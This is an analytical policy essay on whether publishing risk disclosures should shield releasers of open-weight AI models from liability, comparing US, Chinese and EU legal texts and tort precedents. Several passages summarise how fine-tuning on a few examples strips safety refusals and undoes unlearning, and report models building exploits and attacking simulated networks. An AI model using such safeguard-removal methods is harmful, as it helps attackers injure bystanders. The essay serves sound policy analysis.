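# Whether risk disclosure can stand in for liability when AI model weights are released openly

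## What open release changes, and what disclosure and liability are for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Whoever first publishes the weights, the releaser, usually adds a risk disclosure, which describes the model's known dangers, limits and test results. Some laws and bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they publish this kind of information. Whether that trade is sensible depends on what disclosure and liability each do, and open release affects both.

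Suppose a company publishes the weights of a strong coding model with a page of warnings. According to the page, the model can write working attack code, the company has trained it to refuse most such requests, and further training can undo the refusals. A stranger downloads the files, removes the refusals and puts the altered copy online under a new name. Someone else uses that copy to break into the network of a small medical clinic and posts the patients' records, and one patient loses a job because of what the records reveal.

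The intruder ought to pay, but may be abroad, anonymous or broke. The stranger who altered the model may be known only by a username. The clinic has little money and was running old software. The company is solvent, has a known address, and warned of almost exactly this harm. The patient never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. This leaves open who should pay and whether the company's warning should affect the answer.

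The case is plausible. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 finding about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

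### What a download contains and what it allows

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model's abilities. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers and runs them through the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The files take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes with each weight rounded to half a byte.

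Model weights do not include a record of how the model was trained. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the release leaves out the training data and pipeline. (The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which releases models itself.) Downstream users, meaning anyone who hosts, alters, builds on or uses the model after release, depend on what the releaser chooses to write down about the training.

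Downstream users who have the files on their own machines can run the model offline, where no one else can see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs resemble those examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters. Users can then publish the result as a derivative model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone.

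Fine-tuning is just as effective at removing safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, as Tse and colleagues report, and an attacker doesn't have to collect them because the safety-trained model will generate them on request. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but some of the best methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the older GLM-5.2, it stated that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

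Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes also weakens a model's refusals accidentally, so the hospital that trains on its discharge letters may end up with a less safe model and not know it. This complicates any rule that shifts responsibility to whoever last altered the model.

Releasers attach licences to their models. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, permits use, modification and distribution, but requires large businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. A licence gives the releaser a legal claim against users who break it, if the releaser can find them, but it does not stop the files from running.

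### What the releaser gives up

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own apps and programming interface, and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Until then, like any host of a closed model, it could watch for abuse, ban accounts, tighten a filter when someone found a hole in it, or switch the model off. After the upload, Moonshot kept those powers over its own service but had none of them over anyone else's copy.

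Three of the losses matter most for liability. The releaser can no longer see what people do with the model, so it cannot spot misuse or trace an incident to a culprit. It cannot withdraw copies. It also cannot force an update. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the correction helps only where downstream users choose to install it. Warnings have a similar limit, because the releaser can edit its page at any time but usually has no list of the people who downloaded the model under the old text.

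A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot reverse any of this once the weights are out. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Hosted and openly released models differ less than they seem to. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to override safeguards. Hosts also see requests but know little about how the answers are used. A releaser can try to mark its weights so that investigators can recognise derivatives, though such marks survive poorly once outsiders control the files. The main difference is that a host still controls the model, so it can act soon after it learns of an abuse.

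### Why openness is worth protecting

The features of open release that worry regulators also attract users. The developer cannot withdraw or alter a model once someone has downloaded it, so a business can build on it without fear that the supplier will retire it. The developer also cannot monitor the model's use, so a bank or ministry can run it on data that must stay in-house. AISI lists these advantages alongside the risks and says that some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

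Open-weight models can also cost less to run. In AISI's tests, one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The runs did not all get equally far, but the price difference will matter to a university or a small firm. Open weights also let people adapt models to languages and professions that large developers neglect, and let security teams run a capable model on their own systems during an incident. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that benefits like these may outweigh the added risk.

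Companies that release their weights also benefit. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after Kimi K3 appeared because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. When the weights are public, other companies can serve some of that demand on their own machines. A manager at Z.ai, quoted by Cheung and Wang, describes openness as a condition of entering an American market that would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

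A releaser that profits from release looks less like a benefactor whom the law should spare from liability. But most of the benefit goes to strangers who never pay the releaser anything. The best argument for some kind of exemption is that a releaser that had to pay in full for every harm, while receiving only a small share of the benefit, might keep back models that the public would be better off having.

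### Open models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* placed Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol in July 2026. When K3.1 Pro arrived in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) called these scores a first for a model about to become open-weight. Moonshot published the weights in early November. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's new open model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI's general index, as compiled by May, showed an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly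 tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Although the network had no active defenders, the testers concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The clinic in the example has a system of this kind.

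The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. Hardly anyone has a home computer that can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory, and fine-tuning a model that large takes even more equipment. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models therefore changes little, because few people have the computing power to do serious harm with them. This seems right for a lone amateur, but only for a while. One well-equipped team can strip the safeguards and publish the result. Others then only need to download it or rent time on a machine that runs it. Small models also catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

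### From releaser to bystander

Several people stand between the company that trained the model and the patient who lost a job, and any of them might have prevented the harm.

- The releaser trains the model, tests it, decides to publish and writes the risk disclosure.
- A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores the files and hands them out.
- A modifier fine-tunes the model and publishes a derivative, with or without a disclosure of its own.
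- An integrator builds the original or a derivative into a product or service for others, say a booking assistant for clinics.
- An end user types the requests, honestly or otherwise.
- A bystander suffers harm from a use of the model that they neither chose nor took part in.

Everyone between the releaser and the bystander is a downstream user. One firm can play several of these roles, and a given harm may not involve all of them (the break-in at the clinic involved no integrator). The parties differ enormously in what they can do about a known risk. The releaser may have licence terms with the people who download its model, but it has no relationship with the bystander, who has to seek compensation under the general law of injuries.

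### The basic forms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the damage. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A person is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a pre-release test costs $200,000 and would lower the chance of a $50 million loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500,000, which exceeds the cost of the test, so a releaser that skips it is careless by Hand's measure. Causation tends to be harder to prove for open models. The releaser can reply that the intruder made a free, criminal choice, or that another open model would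 have worked just as well.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Courts have long applied it to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals, reasoning that whoever chooses the activity should pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The victim still has to show that the activity caused the harm.

Product liability covers injuries from defective products. American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect: a mistake in making the particular item, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Injured bystanders, as well as buyers, can often sue under these rules. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product, and model weights given away for free are an even harder case.

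The duty to warn is the duty to tell people about a danger they would not otherwise know about. A maker that knows or ought to know of such a danger and does not warn of it may be liable in negligence or for a defective product. Disclosure is already part of liability law, since a good warning can be a defence. It is a much stronger defence against a person who could have read the warning and acted on it than against the patient in the example.

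### Two jobs each

Liability gives people who can prevent harm a financial reason to do so, and it compensates those who are injured. Other policies can serve one purpose without the other. A public fund could compensate injured people without making any releaser more careful, while a government fine would give releasers a reason to be careful but send the money to the government. A lawsuit serves neither purpose very well if it is against someone who modified the model and is now bankrupt.

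Disclosure works by giving readers information they can act on. An integrator, for example, can compare the test results of two models and pick the one that makes fewer errors about drug doses. Disclosure also lets outsiders check the releaser's claims. Open release makes this checking easier because researchers can run the model themselves and compare its behaviour with what the releaser wrote. Tse and colleagues count this scrutiny among the main benefits of openness. With a hosted model, outsiders can test only what the host lets them reach. But unless the releaser of an open model gives testers early access, they can't start checking until the weights are public and can no longer be recalled.

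Disclosure and liability overlap. A company that has to publish test results has to run the tests, and may fix embarrassing problems before anyone sees them. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents that no disclosure rule would have reached. A demanding disclosure rule might therefore do part of what liability does to encourage care, but it cannot compensate people who are harmed. A legislator who offers immunity for disclosure must either find another source of compensation for the injured patient or decide that the benefits of open release justify leaving the patient without it.

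## How disclose-and-be-exempt rules are written

A disclose-and-be-exempt rule removes or reduces legal liability for people who publish specified information. American legislators have proposed two such rules for AI developers. Legal scholars in China have drafted exemptions for open models, and the European Union has relaxed some of its rules for open-source software and AI. These texts differ in what a developer must publish, who checks it, which harms and claimants the protection covers, and how a developer can lose that protection.

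The rules also differ in whether their drafters had open-weight models in mind. The two American bills offer immunity in return for disclosure, but they don't mention open-weight models and cover them only because their definitions don't exclude them. Most of the Chinese and European provisions are about open release, and they reward developers for releasing a model openly, whether or not they warn of its risks.

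### Two American bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Senate on 12 June 2025. It would protect AI developers from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer relies on their product and its output is wrong. According to the bill's findings, professionals already have a duty to understand their tools and need clear information from developers to meet it. On this view, a developer that has properly explained its product has met its responsibility, and the professional is responsible to the client for the result.

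Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) on 4 February 2026. The bill covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for disasters, which the bill calls "critical harms", if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

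Both bills define a developer by who trained, changed or distributed the model, regardless of how people access it, so a company that publishes weights can qualify. But the size threshold in SB 3444 excludes most of those who release weights. A university lab that gives away a modest model and earns nothing from it would not get an exemption, though it has the best claim to one.

### What the developer has to publish

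The RISE Act requires developers to publish a model card, which describes a model's purpose, training, tests and limits. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the standard drops if the whole industry publishes thin cards. Developers must also publish a model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before the user's first message), any guiding document used in training, and the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers. Developers may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification, but must justify each redaction in writing. They must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

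Parts of this fit open weights badly. A company that runs a medical assistant can publish the system prompt it wrote, but a company that releases only the weights may have no prompt to publish, because each integrator writes its own. The bill partly deals with this by counting anyone who modifies an AI product, or markets it under their own name, as a developer. Each firm in the chain then has to qualify for immunity with its own documents. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters would probably become a developer.

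The bill leaves open whether the original releaser's immunity covers errors that someone else's fine-tuning introduced. Drafters can address this directly. For example, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers liable as manufacturers, with an exception for models that a third party has substantially altered.

SB 3444 requires less detail. The protocol is a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, what it does to reduce the risks, and whether it uses outside assessors. The report names the model and summarises the test results and the steps taken in response. Developers may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and they don't have to explain why. The bill also sets no minimum level of safety. For each threshold, the developer need only illustrate what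 it "may" do on reaching it, so a company could meet its own protocol while committing to very little.

An open releaser might have even less to write than a host, because the section on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones, and the section on monitoring applies only as far as the developer deploys the model itself. The publication requirements also don't apply if the developer has already evaluated an earlier frontier model in a similar way and doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks. A company that releases a slightly improved version every few months could rely on this exception repeatedly, although the improvements might add up to a large change.

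### Who checks it

The RISE Act gives no agency the job of receiving or reviewing the documents, so nobody checks them before a lawsuit. If an injured person sues and the developer claims immunity, a court would have to decide whether the model card was as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, or whether a blacked-out passage had nothing to do with safety. These questions are technical, and arguing them against an AI company would be expensive for a single plaintiff.

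SB 3444 is similar, but it also gives developers with a comparable protocol a shortcut to qualifying. One version of the shortcut requires an agreement with a US federal agency that gives the agency access to the developer's models, supports its evaluations, and lets the government release information about models already public. The developer certifies to the state's attorney general that it has such an agreement. A false statement in the certificate violates the act, though the bill sets no penalty for one. This route is the only part of either bill that involves an outside tester. The agency doesn't have to finish, or even start, its tests before release, and for open weights, testing them afterwards may be too late to be of much use.

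The other version of the shortcut requires only that the developer agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. The bill does not make the shield depend on whether the developer then complies with them.

### Which harms and which claimants

The RISE Act's immunity covers an "error" that arises when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. An error is an output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It can also be a failure to do something the developer claims the product can do. A wrong drug dose is an error, but working attack code given to an intruder who asked for it is not, because the output is correct.

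Within that area the bill blocks claims from everyone, including bystanders. Suppose an engineer uses a model to check the design of a balcony, the model leaves out a load, and the balcony falls on a passer-by. The passer-by never hired the engineer and had no reason to read a model card, but can't sue the developer for the error. The passer-by can still sue the engineer, who is probably insured. The bill is easier to defend than a general immunity because it applies only where another party already owes a duty of care.

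SB 3444 has no such party to fall back on, and most victims of the critical harms it covers would be bystanders. The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that has no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

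Smaller harms stay under ordinary law. If a developer carelessly enabled $900 million of damage in one of these ways, the victims could sue for all of it, but at $1 billion they would lose their claim. Supporters could argue that only losses on this scale threaten to bankrupt a developer, so developers need a shield only from these. But these are also the cases with the most victims, and the bill gives those victims no other source of compensation.

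The condition about human intervention causes another problem for open models. If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of a $2 billion cyberattack, the damage is not a critical harm and the developer has no immunity. If the gang starts the model and leaves it to run on its own, the developer may be immune. With a hosted model, the company's logs could help show which of these happened. With a downloaded model, any logs are on the gang's machine, so the developer's immunity would depend on a fact that neither the developer nor the victims can easily prove.

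### How a developer loses the protection

Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. Missing the deadline ends the immunity only if the harm comes after the deadline and the missing update is a proximate cause of it (roughly, a cause close enough for the law to count).

Suppose a releaser learns on 1 March that its model confuses micrograms with milligrams in children's prescriptions, and posts nothing. If the error injures a child on 20 March, the releaser is still immune because the deadline to disclose has not passed. If it injures a child on 10 April, the family can sue, but only if the missing update caused the injury. The doctor's practice may have downloaded the model in January and never looked at the model card again, in which case the releaser can argue that an update would have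 changed nothing. A host could hardly argue this, because it can put a notice on the doctor's screen or correct the model. So the fewer downstream users check for updates, the less legal risk a releaser takes by not posting them, unless a court decides that the silence was reckless.

SB 3444 imposes no duty to update. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", but it keeps its exemption if it breaks the protocol later. This is a serious gap for hosted models, because much of misuse prevention happens after launch. The rule suits open models better, though probably by accident, because a developer loses most of its control once it releases the weights.

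Both bills withhold protection from reckless developers, but neither defines recklessness. American courts often take it to mean consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A releaser's risk disclosure is good evidence that the releaser knew about the risk. The company in the clinic example can't claim ignorance of dangers it warned about. It would have to show that the risk was justified, perhaps because the model had large benefits or because equally capable models were already available. If courts accept such arguments easily, the exception will rarely matter. Otherwise, a releaser may lose its immunity because it described the dangers frankly, when a vaguer disclosure would have preserved it.

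### Illinois enacted disclosure without immunity

The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026).

The state then enacted another bill, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents to the state. From 2028, the largest must also publish a full safety framework and pay for yearly independent audits. The act covers open weights because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for modification and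 copying.

Developers who comply with the act's disclosure, reporting and audit provisions get no protection from lawsuits in return. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a safe harbour (a legal protection that applies when stated conditions are met), but it only lets a developer satisfy the Illinois rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue for a breach of the act itself, but the act doesn't stop them from suing for negligence.

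### Chinese drafts that reward openness

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) is a scholars' draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Article 90 covers products derived from a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that others adapt. Whoever develops, provides or uses the derived product is liable for unlawful harm. The foundation model's provider shares that liability if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures. The liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from either of them. Article 90 exempts open-source models from this shared liability, and Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law.

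Neither article requires a warning, and Article 95 would remove a duty to give one. It would exempt free open-source models from the whole law, including Article 33 of the draft, which would make AI providers tell users about their products' functional limits and potential risks. But the draft can only remove liability that it would create. Neither article repeals China's general law on wrongful harm and defective products, so a victim could presumably still sue under that.

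Several of the drafters explain their thinking in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* (*Artificial Intelligence Law*), a collection of short essays. Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai, argues that the provider of an open model can hardly restrain what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an open-source ecosystem the industry depends on. The argument works well for Article 90, where a provider shares liability for failing to act against a downstream user, because the releaser of downloadable weights usually can't act. It works less well for Article 95, which also removes duties that a releaser could meet, such as describing the model's risks when it publishes the weights.

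A separate Chinese project comes closer to granting immunity in exchange for disclosure. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a model statute by a group of scholars (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025), exempts people from legal liability if they provide "certain code modules necessary for AI development" free and open-source and "clearly disclose their functions and associated safety/security risks". Kazeeva (2026) reproduces this exemption, now Article 83, in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* and reports that the open-source provisions carried over unchanged from version 2.0. The first version, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), has no open-source exemption in its chapter on legal responsibilities.

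This is the clearest disclose-and-be-exempt rule for open release in any of the texts, but it applies only to code modules. Under the next paragraph of Article 83, anyone who provides AI itself free and open-source must show a compliance and governance framework that meets national standards, and matching safety measures. Even then, liability only "may" be reduced or waived. The draft's definition of open-source AI lists model weights among its core elements, so published weights almost certainly fall under the stricter paragraph. As Kazeeva points out, the draft doesn't define "certain code modules" or explain how far the reduction goes. On the most natural reading, though, the drafters considered a clear warning enough for a component but not for a working model.

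Neither Chinese text is law. *中國人工智能立法* (*China's AI Legislation*), an essay published in June 2026, treats a national AI law as still to be drafted.

### What the European Union relaxes

The EU's AI Act imposes regulatory duties on companies and backs them with fines. Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless the act prohibits them, treats them as high-risk or subjects them to special transparency rules. Article 53(2) exempts providers of general-purpose models from two duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. They do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give integrators information about the model's capabilities and limits.

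The provider must still publish a summary of its training content, and models with "systemic risk" don't qualify for the exemption. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, carry this risk. Kazeeva finds the open-source exemption "of very limited practical value", partly because the open-source community would expect most of the waived disclosures anyway.

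European law lets some open releasers disclose less, whereas the American bills would have them disclose more. Neither AI Act article protects anyone from a private lawsuit, so a releaser that doesn't have to write documentation for integrators can still be sued by someone its model has injured.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that recital 13 treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion doesn't require the supplier to disclose any risks.

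The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Injured people will sue under those national laws. The 1985 directive that it replaces still governs older products, including the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot uploaded in July 2026. The new directive should cover the weights of any model Moonshot first releases after the December date.

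Many open-weight companies will struggle to show that they act outside a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing for the weights. Wernick and Meding (2026) point out in *Position* that under the AI Act, a free download can count as supply in the course of a commercial activity, a phrase they call ambiguous. Moonshot offers paid hosting and has separate agreements with large resellers, so it would be strange to call it non-commercial. A student who posts a fine-tuned model for fun has a much stronger case for being non-commercial.

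It is also unclear whether open weights count as open-source software. According to a comparison on the EU site Interoperable Europe, the AI Act's wording refers to public weights, while the liability directive refers to openly shared source code. Most open-weight releases leave out the training code. The liability exclusion was apparently written with conventional software in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it also covers open weights. If it does, a person injured by a defect in a free model can still claim against a company that built the model into a commercial product.

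### The clinic case under each text

The company in the opening example had warned of almost exactly the kind of break-in that exposed the clinic's records, but that warning would not free it from liability under any of these texts.

Neither American bill applies to this case. The intruder was not a professional serving a client, so the RISE Act does not apply, however good the model card was. It would have applied if a doctor at the same clinic had relied on the model and prescribed the wrong dose. SB 3444 does not apply because the damage was far too small and a person directed the attack.

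The Chinese scholars' draft would spare the company from sharing the modifier's liability whether or not it had published the warning. Under the Model AI Law, the warning might count towards the required safety measures, but the company would still need the governance framework. A court could then reduce the company's liability or leave it unchanged.

In Europe, the company is probably too commercial to qualify for the exclusion in the liability directive. The patient may still get nothing under the directive, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and some loss of data, but not a lost job or a breach of privacy by itself. A claim for those would have to rest on other law, such as national negligence rules. The stranger who removed the model's refusals and posted the modified version for free might well qualify for the exclusion,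 despite having done more than the company to cause the break-in.

| Text | What must be published | Who checks | Harms and claimants covered | What forfeits protection | Written for open weights? | Does the warning protect the company in the clinic case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US bill) | Model card, model specification, documentation for professionals | No agency; a court if someone sues | Errors in licensed professionals' work for clients; all claimants | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, or a late update that causes harm | No, but reaches them | No: no professional use and no "error" |
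| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | Safety protocol and transparency report | No agency by default; a federal agency may test under one shortcut | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, by listed routes; all claimants | Intent, recklessness, or breach of the protocol before release | No, but reaches them | No: damage too small, and a person directed the attack |
| Scholars' draft (China), by Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Nobody | Shared liability for harm by derived AI (Art. 90); everything in the draft (Art. 95) | Charging for the model, under Art. 95 | Yes, for open-source models | Irrelevant: the exemption applies without it |
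| Model AI Law 3.0 (China), by Zhou and colleagues | Functions and risks, for code modules; proof of a governance framework, for whole AI systems | Not specified in Art. 83; national standards set the test for whole systems | Legal liability in general; all claimants | Failing to meet the conditions | Yes | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 2(12) and 53(2) | Weights, architecture and usage information, for general-purpose models | EU and national regulators | None: relaxes regulatory duties only | Systemic risk (models); prohibited, high-risk or special transparency uses (systems) | Art. 53(2) yes; Art. 2(12) covers open-source systems generally | No: lawsuits are unaffected |
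| EU Product Liability Directive, from the European Union | Nothing | A court if someone sues | Claims under the directive for defective products | Commercial activity | No, and may not reach them | No: the company is probably commercial, though the patient's loss may fall outside the directive |

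## Where the law already lets a warning end liability, and where it does not

A warning can already protect a supplier from liability in some cases. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder for free often owes them little more than a warning about defects the lender knows of, such as a cracked rung. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But a tyre maker that provides a clear warning label can still lose a lawsuit brought by a mechanic who ignored it, and an injured passer-by who never saw the label can also sue.

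These rules developed around physical things and land. They are settled law in the places that adopted them, but none of the rulings below concerned model weights. Applying the rules to someone who releases weights is an analogy, and a court could reject it by deciding that weights are not a "product."

### Gifts and loans

American judges often take their rules from the Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. A Restatement rule becomes law in a state only when its courts adopt it. Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers anyone who supplies a movable object. Suppliers are liable for physical harm if they know or have reason to know that the object is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, have no reason to believe users will realise this, and don't take reasonable care to tell them. Section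 405 applies the same rule to lenders.

The law does not require a warning about an obvious danger. In *Villanueva v. Nowlin* (Wood, 1966), a borrowed welding machine had no protective doors around its fan. A worker slipped, put out a hand to steady himself and hit the moving blades. New Mexico's highest court ruled for the lender because anyone could see at a glance that the doors were missing.

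Sellers and manufacturers usually have to look for defects as well as warn of the ones they know about, but people who lend for free don't have to look. Justia's *CACI No. 1224. Negligence*, a page of notes to a standard California jury instruction, quotes a rule that free lenders need only warn of defects they actually know about, whether the claim comes from the borrower or a third person. *Howell v. Amerson*, a 1967 Georgia case, quotes an older version, under which a lender is not liable for failing to mention something he did not know, "whether he ought to have known it or not".

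German law is also lenient. Under section 521 of the Civil Code (translated in LawEuro's *Title 4. Donation*), donors are responsible only for intent and gross negligence. Sections 523 and 524 make them pay for damage from defects they fraudulently conceal. LawEuro's *Title 6. Gratuitous loan* (2021) gives nearly identical rules for lenders. In 1984, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the gift standard to a maker of potato products that had given a farmer its leftover pulp as cattle feed. The farmer lost several bulls and argued that the company should have warned him about the feed, but the court held that ordinary carelessness in failing to warn was not enough to make a donor liable.

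Under recreational-use statutes in American states, landowners who let people hike or fish for free generally have no duty to keep the land safe or to warn of hazards. Owners typically lose this protection if they charge for entry, or if they wilfully or maliciously fail to warn of a danger. Legislatures passed these statutes to open more private land to the public, which is close to the argument for protecting open releases of model weights.

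### Companies that give things away

In *Davis v. Sanderman*, an Iowa case from 1938, the lender of a machine received only "the satisfaction which comes from having done a good turn for a neighbor". Making such a person pay for an accident seems unfair, and might stop people from lending. The lender also tends to know no more about the machine than the borrower.

A student who posts a fine-tuned model for fun fits this description well. A commercial releaser such as Moonshot doesn't, and it also knows far more about how it trained and tested the model than anyone who downloads it.

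American courts have distinguished between generosity and marketing. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), a free sample of a hair product damaged a beautician's hair. The Texas Supreme Court held that a company that gives out samples in the hope of later sales is in the same position as a seller. The newer Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability also covers more than sales. Its first section, quoted in Ausness's *Danger Is My Business* (2014), applies to businesses "selling or otherwise distributing" products. Similarly, in the recreational-use case *Ducey v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to treat a recreation area as free, because visitors paid a business on the site and the government took a share of that business's revenue.

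So in the United States, a company that releases weights to win customers would probably struggle to qualify as a donor. The German potato case is more favourable to the company, although the pulp given away in that case was waste, whereas the weights are the company's main asset.

The rule for lenders fits AI awkwardly, even when a releaser is genuinely giving the weights away. A lender who must warn only about known defects has no legal reason to look for others. That may be acceptable for a ladder, which the borrower can inspect as easily as the lender. But only the releaser can test the weights before they become impossible to recall, and under this rule a releaser that never tested for hacking ability might owe no warning about it. A rule that exempts releasers from liability if they disclose risks can avoid this problem by also requiring them to test.

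The lenient rule also has an exception for people who hand dangerous things to someone unsuitable. Under this exception, called negligent entrustment, suppliers are liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the person is unfit to control the thing (Colorado Bar Association, 2018). A warning does not remove this liability, because the fault lies in handing the thing over at all. A victim could argue that anyone who publishes weights openly knows that some downloaders will be criminals. The releaser would reply that the doctrine requires knowledge about a particular person, which seems right on the usual wording. On that reading, a releaser is safer if it never asks who is downloading.

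### A warning does not excuse an unsafe design

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a tyre manufacturer despite its explicit warning. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A red and yellow label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned users never to combine these two sizes because the explosion could kill them. Martinez ignored all the instructions on the label, though he believed the rim was 16 inches.

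Martinez's lawyers argued that a stronger steel wire in the edge of the tyre would have prevented the explosion, not that the warning was unclear. The technology for making that wire was widely available by 1975, and three competitors had used one by 1982. Goodrich adopted it for another line of tyres in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

The court followed comment l to section 2 of the newer Restatement, which requires a manufacturer to design a risk out of a product when it reasonably can, rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention, or may have little reason to follow it. A warning is therefore not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The court rejected comment j in the older Restatement, which let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning.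 Juries can still count a good warning in the manufacturer's favour, and when no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

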